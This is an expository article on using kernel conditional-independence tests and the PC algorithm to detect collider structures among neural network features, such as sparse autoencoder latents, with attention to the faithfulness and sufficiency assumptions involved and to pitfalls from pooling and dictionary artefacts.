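# Using Kernel V-Structure Tests to Find Which Neural Network Features Jointly Cause Another, and the Faithfulness Assumptions This Requires

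## Colliders, causal graphs and the variables inside a network

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers causes and effects from data, usually observational data. In a collider, or V-structure, two variables that do not cause each other both cause a third. The two causes are independent but become dependent once the value of their common effect is known. In the other structures that link three variables with two arrows, the two outer variables are dependent and become independent once the middle one is known. This difference can reveal something about causes even in data that record only associations. Kernel independence tests can detect it without assuming that the causes act linearly or in any other fixed form.

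Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the work is finding which internal quantities determine later ones. A researcher could record a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and use a V-structure test to look for two earlier quantities X and Y that jointly determine a later quantity Z. Whether the test can identify them depends on what counts as a variable, what "jointly determine" means, and assumptions that statisticians formulated with medicine and economics in mind.

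### The forward pass as a causal model

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write it as a recursion: the activations at layer 0 are the input, $a^{(0)} = x$, and each later layer is a function of the one before, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. With the weights fixed, $x$ determines every later activation, so the only randomness comes from $x$. When a researcher draws inputs from some distribution, such as passages of web text, each activation is a random variable, and two activations can be dependent or independent.

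A neural network closely fits the standard definition of a structural causal model. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) defines such a model as having background variables that come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and a function that assigns a value to every other variable. In a network, the input is the background variable and the layers supply the functions. Unlike in most textbook cases, the inner variables have no noise of their own, which causes problems when a test has to condition on a variable.

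The template does not specify which variables to use. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that a network can be treated as a causal model with anywhere from one variable, its output, to about a billion, one for each neuron.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Neurons are easy to record but often hard to interpret, because many are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on each. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector of latents, $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and then reconstructs $h$ from them as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$.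 Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of active latents, so only a few latents are active on any one input, and those few tend to match single concepts such as sport or a grammatical form. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that correspond to a concept. A statistical test doesn't require that correspondence, so here a feature is any single number read from the activations, whether a neuron's value or an SAE latent.

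Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have one more part that matters here. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

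where $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something removes it. For a causal graph this means that Z can have direct causes many layers back, and a search confined to the preceding layer can miss them.

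### Graphs, paths and separation

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the one at its head. For networks, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines X as a parent of Z if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, some change in the value of X changes Z. The setting counts even if no real input ever produces it.

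A path is a sequence of distinct nodes in which an arrow, pointing either way, joins each node to the next. A node Z in the middle of a path can sit in a chain (X → Z → Y), a fork (X ← Z → Y) or a collider (X → Z ← Y). A collider is unshielded when no arrow joins X and Y.

D-separation is the rule for reading independences off a graph. A set S of variables with known values blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. X and Y are d-separated given S when S blocks every path between them. The collider condition is counterintuitive because learning the value of another variable can open a blocked path.

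*Collider*, a wiki page from Machinelearning, illustrates this with an example it attributes to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two fair coins are tossed, and a bell rings if they match. If we don't know whether the bell rang, seeing heads on the first coin leaves the second equally likely to be heads or tails. If we know it rang, only two of the four equally likely outcomes remain, heads-heads and tails-tails, so we can infer the second coin from the first. We can do the same if the bell stayed silent, because the coins must then differ. Neither coin affects the other, but knowing whether the bell rang rules out half the possible outcomes, and the coins are dependent within those that remain.

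The effect is less extreme if the bell rings when at least one coin lands heads. Given a ring, the second coin is heads with probability 2/3. If we also learn that the first coin is heads, that probability falls back to 1/2. DAGitty's tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* covers this pattern as "explaining away". Once one cause accounts for the effect, there is less reason to believe in the other.

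In chains and forks, by contrast, the two end variables are normally dependent and become independent once the middle one is known. Chains and forks imply the same independences, so they cannot be distinguished using observational data. An unshielded collider implies a different set of independences.

### What ties the graph to the data

d-separation is a fact about a drawing. To use it on data a researcher needs assumptions, and it is worth keeping them apart, since a trained network may satisfy one and break another.

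Under the *causal Markov condition*, every separation in the graph implies an independence in the data. In a chain X → Z → W, for example, X carries no further information about W once Z is known.

*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) gives a standard counterexample from Hesslow. The contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly, but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill and thrombosis would be independent in the data despite the arrow between them in the graph.

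Discovery algorithms rely mostly on two consequences of faithfulness, which Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012) separated and named in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*. Under the first, *adjacency faithfulness*, two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. The bell that rings for at least one head satisfies this, because the bell depends on each coin whether or not one conditions on the other. The bell that rings when the coins match violates it, because seeing heads on the first coin leaves the chance of a ring at exactly one half.

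*Orientation faithfulness* concerns unshielded triples. If X → Z ← Y, then X and Y are dependent given any set of other variables that contains Z. If the triple is a chain or a fork, they are dependent given any set that excludes Z. A chain X → Z → Y violates this condition if X and Y are independent. Both conditions follow from faithfulness, but *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) notes that together they do not imply it.

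*Causal sufficiety* means that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. Suppose an unrecorded feature A drives both X and Z, and another, B, drives both Y and Z, with A and B independent. Then X and Y are independent, each is dependent on Z, and X and Y become dependent given Z. This is the full pattern expected of a collider at Z, even though neither X nor Y affects Z. The problem is a real concern inside a network, because the input is a common cause of nearly everything. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) state that sufficiency holds only approximately in transformers, citing the residual stream and the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

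In interpretability, "faithfulness" has another meaning that is easy to confuse with the causal one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as the degree to which an explanation accurately represents a model's true reasoning process. In practice, researchers often measure it by comparing outputs. Sun and Toneva, for instance, count an interpretation as faithful to within an error η if its output is within η of the output of the circuit it describes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, class such scores as validation metrics, which measure how well a description did on a test. Faithfulness in the causal sense is instead an identification assumption, one of the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data.

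An explanation of a feature can be perfectly faithful even when the network's activations violate causal faithfulness. Suppose X and Y are independent binary features, each active half the time, and Z is active exactly when they agree. "Z detects agreement between X and Y" is then a perfectly faithful explanation of Z, but the activations violate causal faithfulness because X is marginally independent of Z despite being its parent.

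### The PC algorithm on three variables

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns these assumptions into a procedure. It removes edges in an adjacency stage, then adds arrowheads in an orientation stage. Three variables are enough to show both stages. Let X and Y be the coins and Z the bell that rings if at least one lands heads, and suppose the algorithm is given no information about how they are connected.

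The algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with an undirected edge. It then tests whether each pair is independent with nothing held fixed. X and Y are independent, so the algorithm removes their edge and records the set that separated them, which here is the empty set. X and Z are dependent, as are Y and Z, so those edges stay. It then repeats the tests with one neighbouring variable held fixed. X and Z are still dependent given Y (when Y is tails, the bell copies X), and so are Y and Z given X, so the algorithm keeps both edges.

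The remaining graph is X – Z – Y with no edge between X and Y, which is called an unshielded triple. The algorithm then checks whether Z is in the set that separated X from Y. Z is not in that set, so the algorithm draws X → Z ← Y. If the true graph were a chain, X and Y would have become independent only after conditioning on Z, so Z would have been in the separating set. The algorithm would then have left both edges undirected, because two chains and a fork all fit that result. In larger graphs, further rules orient the remaining edges where possible.

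In this run, the algorithm never checked whether X and Y become dependent once Z is known. It assumed they do, relying on orientation faithfulness, and that assumption can fail. Given a chain X → Z → Y whose ends happen to be independent, PC removes the edge between X and Y in the first round of tests, finds Z absent from the separating set and wrongly orients the triple as a collider. To fix this, Ramsey and colleagues propose Conservative PC, which also tests the other candidate separating sets. In this chain, it finds that X and Y are independent both with and without conditioning on Z, so it marks the triple as unfaithful instead of orienting it.

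PC fails differently on the matching bell. All three pairs are independent, so PC removes all three edges in the first round and returns an empty graph. Adding noise does not fix this. Marx and colleagues consider an effect that equals 1 when two fair coins differ, except that a biased third coin flips the result with some probability p below one half. Every pair is still independent, but the three variables are not jointly independent, because all three equal 1 with probability p/4 instead of the 1/8 that joint independence would require. Only a test of all three variables together can detect this dependence.

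Within a forward pass, later layers of a network cannot affect earlier ones, so if X and Y come before Z, any edge between either of them and Z must point towards Z. This settles part of PC's task, but which edges exist is still uncertain, and finding them relies mostly on adjacency faithfulness. For the same reason, the dependence between X and Y given Z is used somewhat differently than in PC. In the matching-bell case, it indicates two edges that no pairwise test can find.

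### Two senses of joint determination

"X and Y jointly determine Z" can mean that both are parents of Z in Geiger and colleagues' sense, which is that each affects Z under some setting of all the other variables. It can also mean, more strongly, that the effect of X on Z depends on the value of Y.

If the bell is replaced with a display that shows the number of heads, both coins are parents of the display, but they jointly determine it only in the weaker sense, because heads on the first coin adds one to the count whatever the second coin does. The stronger sense applies to the matching bell, because turning the first coin from tails to heads starts the ringing if the second coin is heads and stops it if the second is tails. If $Z = f(X, Y)$, the weaker sense requires that $f$ vary with each argument, and the stronger sense requires that the change $f(x', y) - f(x, y)$ vary with $y$ for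 some $x$ and $x'$. The product $XY$ meets the stronger requirement, but the sum $X + Y$ does not.

The distinction matters because a V-structure test responds to both. When the display shows exactly one head, the coins must differ, so they are just as dependent given the count as given the matching bell. A positive result therefore supports the claim that X and Y both affect Z, as far as the assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that they interact. Showing that a network computes a conjunction, for instance that Z requires both a negation and a positive adjective, requires a further argument.

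### Why test observations when the weights are available

This may seem an indirect way to study a system with nothing hidden. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest parts of a deep learning model with perfect precision, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain. Researchers can read the weights, or they can use patching, which means overwriting an activation during a forward pass and seeing what changes.

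Elhage and colleagues show that the residual stream creates "virtual weights" between any pair of layers, the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Few of these products are likely to be exactly zero, so judging by the weights alone, almost everything connects to almost everything in later layers. Which connections matter depends on the values that features take on actual text, and the weights do not contain that information.

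Patching answers causal questions, but Yin and colleagues note that methods which make one intervention per candidate edge need more compute as the set of components grows. With 16,384 SAE latents at each of two layers, there are about 268 million candidate edges, before counting pairs of parents. Gradient-based approximations need less compute but still require forward and backward passes through the model. An observational method runs the model once over a body of text, stores the activations, and does everything else on the stored numbers. This reduces the number of model runs but not the number of hypotheses. Constraint-based algorithms such as PC also scale poorly, which is partly why Yin and colleagues chose sparse regression over independence tests. A V-structure test therefore makes most sense on a shortlist of candidates.

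Stored activations also come from inputs like those the network normally receives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the simpler forms of ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's contribution, can push activations outside the range that data produce. A feature may then seem to matter because the network is in a state it never otherwise enters. Replacing the activation with one from another input of the same task avoids much of this problem but requires suitable pairs of inputs. An observational test does not push activations out of range, but it cannot show what Z would do under combinations of X and Y values that never occur in the text.

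Joshi and colleagues insist that association alone does not establish a cause. If an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activation and the refusal. A V-structure test relies on the Markov condition, faithfulness and sufficiency instead of an experiment, so its conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. Intervention also requires assumptions. For patching, Lin and Liu list the assumption that overwriting an activation does not switch on a parallel circuit that is dormant in normal operation. They examined ten hand-selected interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

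## Choosing the features and checking that their graph has no cycles

A V-structure test assumes an acyclic graph, and the graph of a forward pass is acyclic only for some choices of variables. "The feature for French text" could refer to many variables, because a model may represent French at ten different layers and at every token (a word or word fragment in the text). Each combination of layer and token position gives a separate number with its own causes and effects.

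### Arrows within a layer and between layers

A transformer computes all the features of one layer at one position in parallel from the same input, so none can cause another in that pass. If a researcher overwrites one neuron, the other neurons in its layer keep their values. Two features computed in parallel can still be strongly dependent, as features for French and for accented letters would be, but an edge between them could only represent earlier causes that they share. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) learn a single-layer graph from SAE latents in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, and a "parent" in that graph is a broader concept, not a cause.

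Features in successive layers can have a real edge between them, and the order of computation fixes its direction. Only attention moves information between positions, and in a model that predicts the next token it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. A feature at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can therefore affect one at layer $\ell'$ and position $t'$ only if $\ell < \ell'$ and $t \le t'$. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ordering to trace how features produce a model's output on a single prompt. Every edge leads to a higher layer, so the graph has no cycles. This is also true for models whose attention can draw on later positions.

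The layer number has to count attention and MLP modules separately. In the residual-stream equation given earlier, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it, so an attention output in layer 5 can affect an MLP neuron in layer 5.

Taking X and Y from the same layer helps because no arrow can then join them. If both affect Z, the collider at Z is therefore unshielded. X and Y may still be dependent through shared causes.

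The layer of Z matters too, because the residual stream carries features forward. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tracked SAE features through GPT-2 Small and found that 60–70% persisted from one layer to the next in the later layers. If a feature at layer 8 is mostly a copy of one computed at layer 5, candidate parents from layer 6 come too late to explain it. Z should come from the layer where the feature first appears.

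### Unrolling recurrence and generation

A recurrent network applies the same function at every step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is its internal state at step $t$. Unit A can affect unit B at one step and B can affect A at the next, so a graph with one node per unit can contain a cycle. Unrolling the network gives each unit a new node at every step, so all the arrows point forward in time. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) calls the unrolled version the full-time causal graph and the version with one node per series the summary causal graph. Most discovery methods for time series are designed to recover the summary graph, which can contain cycles even when the full-time graph has none.

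Generating text token by token adds a similar loop to a transformer. The token the model produces at one position becomes its input at the next, so a feature in the top layer can affect one in the bottom layer one position later. Ordering the variables by layer alone therefore no longer rules out cycles, but ordering them by position first and layer second does, because every arrow leads either to a later position or to a later layer at the same position. If the model picks its tokens at random from its predicted distribution, each random draw is one more background variable.

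This feedback is absent when a researcher runs the model on text that people wrote, because the model's predictions do not affect which token comes next. The same features can therefore have different graphs in human-written text and in text the model generates.

*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) argues that the definition of every causal variable should include time, partly because familiar variables such as inflation and precipitation are aggregates over time. In a network, a layer and a token position together correspond to a time stamp.

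### How averaging creates cycles

Averaging features over tokens and layers can create a cycle in their graph even though the forward pass has none. Suppose that feature A at token 1 in layer 3 affects feature B at token 2 in layer 5, which affects A at token 3 in layer 7. These three variables form a chain. If the researcher instead records one average of A and one of B for each passage, taken over all positions and layers, the average of A includes both the first and the last variable in the chain, so A causes B and B causes A.

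In stored text, pooling over layers creates this cycle. If A is fixed at layer 3 and B at layer 5, every arrow still points from A to B after averaging over positions. In generated text, pooling over positions is enough to create the cycle, because B at layer 5 can influence the next token, which can then influence A at layer 3. Aggregation can also make a one-way effect between two time series look like a two-way effect, according to a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei cited in *The Granularity Paradox* (2026).

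Pooling also changes which independences hold, even without a cycle. Suppose a feature W causes both X and Y, and both respond to its square. An average of 2 for W over two tokens could come from the values 2 and 2 or from 0 and 4. The squares add up to 8 in the first case and 16 in the second, so X and Y still vary together among passages with the same average W, and conditioning on that average does not make them independent.

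Fan, Gong and Zhang (2024) work this out for all three basic structures in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data*. A collider keeps its pattern because the causes remain independent and the pooled effect is a descendant of every individual collider. Chains and forks generally lose theirs unless at least one of the two links is linear. In simulated chains, they summed each variable over two time steps and ran a kernel conditional independence test on 1,000 data points at the 5% level. When both links were nonlinear, the test wrongly rejected the independence of the two ends given the middle in 58% of runs. When either link was linear, it did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) considers functional form as well as conditional independence, and finds that linear aggregation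 is guaranteed to preserve both only if the causal relations are affine (linear plus a constant). This guarantee rarely applies to a network's features, because few relations between them are affine.

A true collider may still be detectable after pooling if X and Y share no causes. But features inside a network usually do share causes, and conditioning on pooled versions of those causes may not remove the dependence between X and Y, in which case the test will miss the collider.

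Effects that differ in sign between positions can also cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this using estimates of how much each connection in GPT-2 Small contributes to a task, called attribution scores. They ranked the connections with and without letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between lists made the same way from different subsets of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports milder cancellation, 7–13% of the total attribution in five models. These figures measure attribution rather than statistical dependence, so they only suggest how much a pooled V-structure test might lose.

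Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, warn more generally that a graph over averages need not match the graph over the original variables. They instead keep each group of numbers together as one vector-valued variable. For a network, X could be the vector of a feature's values at all positions in one layer. This avoids cancellation, but conditional independence tests become less reliable as the vectors get longer.

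### What remains testable in a cyclic graph

A researcher who keeps the pooled variables needs a theory of cyclic causal models, which are harder to work with than acyclic ones. In an acyclic model, one can evaluate the equations in order, so they always have exactly one solution. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that a cyclic model may have no solution or several. For example, the equations $A = B + 1$ and $B = A$ have no solution, while $A = B$ and $B = A$ have infinitely many. An intervention can also turn a model with one solution into a model with none.

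Mooij and Claassen (2020) prove in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* that Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a relative of PC that allows for unrecorded common causes, gives correct output on cyclic data without modification. The proof covers "simple" models, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution given the remaining variables. It replaces d-separation with σ-separation, under which conditioning on the middle node of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that node has an arrow along the path to a node that shares no cycle with it. It also assumes σ-faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from a σ-separation. The result extends to PC when causal sufficiency holds.

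That output is less informative than it would be for an acyclic graph. Two members of the same cycle stay dependent whatever we condition on, so if X and Y are in a cycle together, they can never appear as independent causes of Z. An arrow into one member of a cycle also shows up as an edge to every other member. Suppose X affects Z, Y affects W, and Z and W affect each other. X and Y will appear to form a collider at Z and another at W, although Y affects Z only through W. A positive result therefore shows only that X and Y both feed into a cycle containing Z, not that both are parents of Z.

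It is also doubtful that pooled activations meet the theory's conditions. Cyclic models are commonly used to describe systems that have settled into equilibrium. A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers and stops, and there is no reason to expect the averages of A and B to obey a stable pair of equations. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (2018) adds that linear cyclic models generally violate σ-faithfulness, which matters for a network whose layers pass information through sums. Returning to the unpooled graph is better, since it is acyclic and the researcher has already recorded it.

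### The sparse autoencoder as a measuring device

Fixing the layer and position is enough to define a neuron, but an SAE latent also depends on the SAE. The network contains only the activation vector $h$, which the SAE approximates as $\hat{h}$, leaving a reconstruction error $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$. Later layers receive all of $h$, so their activations depend on $\varepsilon$ as well as on the latents.

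If a cause of Z lies in the error $\varepsilon$, the graph will be missing one of Z's parents. The error can also add a false parent. If something in $\varepsilon$ affects Z and tends to be active together with latent X, then X and Z will be dependent even if X has no effect on Z. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reproduce an MLP's output from its input, and represented what these missed as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no recorded causes. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest set of transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. On one prompt, a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the garbled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

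Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE divides one concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". If the network uses only whether a token starts with that letter, in either case, Z appears to have two parents instead of one. The two latents are also dependent, because they are never active on the same token. If they were independent and each was active on 10% of tokens, both would be active on 1%. Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by manually grouping related features, and a researcher could similarly add up the split latents and use the sum as X. This requires judging which latents belong together.

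In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to describe, and a more specific latent takes over its role there. Chanin and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty. The word "short" starts with S, so an accurate description would activate two latents, "short" and "starts with S". The SAE can activate only one by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, they found that the main "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", and the "short" latent supplied the missing information. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

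In their toy model, a general feature is active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the general latent is active only when the specific feature is absent, on 20% of inputs, so the two latents never overlap even though the features do. If Z depends on the general feature alone, it now appears to depend on both latents, and its link to the general latent is weaker than its link to the general feature.

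There may be many added parents, each with a weak effect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that each absorbing latent takes over only about 1% of the tokens that the general latent misses. It also finds that 99.99% of the absorbing latents only overlapped with the general latent, contrary to the usual picture of a specific concept nested inside a general one. A test on one absorbing latent would have little to detect, even if the latents together accounted for a sizeable part of the effect on Z.

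The sparsity penalty can also merge parents. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, which may collapse into a single "fruit" direction. Suppose $k$ of them are active, each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent for the whole family saves $\lambda(k-1)$ and adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper whenever $\lambda$ exceeds

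$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ when two concepts are active, and it falls towards $\alpha^2$ as more become active together. If X and Y are two concepts in such a family, the dictionary may contain a single latent for both, but the test needs one for each. Zhang found the predicted ordering in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and found it again in families excluded from the initial analysis.

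SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, note that SAE features overlap so much that no single dictionary is canonical. A concept that is one latent in one dictionary may be spread over several in another, which changes which parents a test can find. Cho and colleagues compared features that respond to a single word, the easiest kind to match between dictionaries. In some SAE families, deleting such a feature did lasting damage to the model's prediction of that word. In another family, LlamaScope, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. Repeating a V-structure test with a second dictionary shows whether the result depends on the first.

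### Dependence from a fixed number of active latents

Some SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token and sets all the others to zero. This makes latents dependent whatever the network does. Let $a_i$ be 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. If exactly $K$ latents are active on every token, the sum of all the $a_i$ is constant, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. Taking the covariance of $a_i$ with that sum and separating out its own term gives

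$$\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = -\mathrm{Var}(a_i)$$

The right-hand side is negative for any latent that is sometimes active and sometimes not, so each such latent must be negatively dependent on at least one other. With four interchangeable latents and $K = 2$, a given pair is active together one time in six, compared with one in four under independence.

In a realistic dictionary the average effect is tiny. If the $d$ latents were interchangeable, the correlation between any two would be $-1/(d-1)$, or about −0.000015 for the 65,536 latents that Miller and colleagues use. Real latents are not interchangeable, so the dependence is likely to concentrate among those that compete for the last few places on the same tokens. These may well be the related features a researcher would pick as X and Y.

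This competition can hide a real collider by making its two causes dependent. It can also offset a positive dependence from a shared cause, so that X and Y look independent when they are not. The TopK rule applies separately at each position, so taking X and Y from different positions avoids the problem. So does recording the latents' values before the TopK step, or using an SAE with a JumpReLU activation, which compares each latent with its own threshold. BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents over a batch of tokens, constrains any single token less tightly.

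### A well-posed triple

A triple is well posed if X, Y and Z each have a fixed token position, X and Y are computed before Z, and the researcher states which dictionary the features come from.

A fixed position can be defined by its role in the text rather than its count from the start, since the tenth token plays different roles in different passages. Haklay and colleagues align texts with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as the subject of the sentence, so that "war" in one text and "Black Plague" in another occupy the same position. When a span contains several tokens, the researcher has to choose one, such as the last, to avoid averaging again. The researcher can also use offsets, such as X at the previous token and Z at the current one.

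For example, a prompt might state the year a war began and leave the model to complete the last two digits of the year it ended. X could be a latent at the starting year and Y a latent at the last token of the prompt, both in layer 5, with Z a latent at the last token in layer 8. Any arrow among the three must then point to Z, because X and Y are in the same layer and cannot affect each other. An arrow from X to Z means that X affects Z by a path that does not pass through Y, though it may pass through unrecorded features in layers 6 and 7. The description of the dictionary should give the SAE used at each layer, its size and activation rule, and whether the values were recorded before or after that rule was applied.

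## How kernel tests detect a V-structure

For a given triple, the data are the values of X, Y and Z on each of n inputs. In a V-structure, X and Y are independent but become dependent once Z is known. Correlation can't reliably test either condition because it can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, if X is symmetric around zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Kernel tests instead use a measure that responds to dependence of any shape.

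### Kernels, Gram matrices and HSIC

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 when the values coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how quickly it falls. Applying the kernel to every pair of inputs gives an n × n Gram matrix K, with entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$. The same step gives a matrix L for Y and a matrix M for Z.

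Every entry of K is positive, so the next step is to centre the matrix by subtracting from each entry its row mean and its column mean, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form this is $\tilde K = HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For example, if X equals 0, 0 and 2 on three inputs and σ = 1, the raw similarity is 1 between the two zeros and 0.14 between a zero and the 2. Centring changes these values to 0.19 and −0.38, so a positive entry now means "more alike than usual" and a negative entry means "less alike than usual".

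The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) multiplies two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and averages the result:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

If inputs that are alike in X also tend to be alike in Y, the signs match and the sum is large. If X and Y are unrelated, the products mostly cancel.

With the product kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$, the centred entry is $(x_i - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)$, and HSIC reduces to the squared covariance of X and Y. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC sums the squared covariances between functions of X and functions of Y over an infinite collection of functions. For Y = X², the collection includes functions close to X², which covary with Y, so HSIC is positive. With unlimited data, HSIC with this kernel is zero only if X and Y are independent.

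HSIC is also the squared size of the difference $P_{XY} - P_X P_Y$ between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would give. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) uses this description, which extends to three variables.

On a finite sample, HSIC is slightly above zero even for independent variables, so the test needs a threshold, which researchers get from a permutation test. They shuffle the values of Y across inputs, which breaks any link with X but preserves each variable's own distribution, and recompute HSIC. A few hundred shuffles show how large HSIC gets by chance, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an HSIC at least as large as the observed one. The false positive rate is correct at any sample size and with any kernel, provided the rows are independent draws, which tokens from one passage are not.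 A poor kernel only reduces the test's power, the chance of detecting a real dependence. Researchers usually set the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs of values, but this rule needs changing for sparse activations.

In a V-structure, X and Y are independent, so this test should *not* reject. But a non-rejection is weak evidence of independence, because n may be too small to detect a dependence.

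### Testing dependence given Z

The other half of the classic check is to test whether X and Y are dependent given Z. If Z takes only a few values, a researcher can run HSIC separately on the inputs that share each value. If Z is continuous, each value appears only once, so the test has to compare inputs with similar values of Z.

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, use regression to test conditional independence. Their test is based on a theorem that Daudin proved in 1980. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when every function of X and Z is uncorrelated with every function of Y, after subtracting each function's average given Z. For jointly Gaussian variables, this is equivalent to a zero partial correlation.

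The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) applies the theorem to Gram matrices:

1. Compute centred Gram matrices for the pair (X, Z), for Y and for Z.
2. Form the matrix $R = \varepsilon(\tilde M + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$, where ε is a small positive constant. Multiplying by R removes whatever a smooth function of Z can predict, a method known as kernel ridge regression.
3. Replace $\tilde K_{XZ}$ with $R\tilde K_{XZ}R$ and $\tilde L$ with $R\tilde L R$.
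4. Compute $T = \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Tr}(R\tilde K_{XZ}R \cdot R\tilde L R)$. Apart from a factor of n, this is HSIC on the residuals.

Shuffling Y no longer gives a valid threshold, because it would break the link between Y and Z as well as any link between X and Y. Zhang and colleagues instead derive the distribution that T should approach under conditional independence, which is that of a weighted sum of squared normal variables. They either simulate this distribution or approximate it with a gamma distribution.

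In their simulations, with 200 or 400 samples and one to five conditioning variables, KCI's false positive rate stayed close to the chosen 1% or 5%. Missed dependences became more common with more conditioning variables, but dropped quickly towards zero when they doubled the sample. They also ran the PC algorithm on data from 100 random four-variable graphs, at sample sizes from 100 to 700. PC found the correct class of graphs more often with KCI than with partial correlation or with an earlier kernel test that permutes values within clusters. But because KCI is more general, it missed far more dependences than partial correlation when the data were linear and Gaussian.

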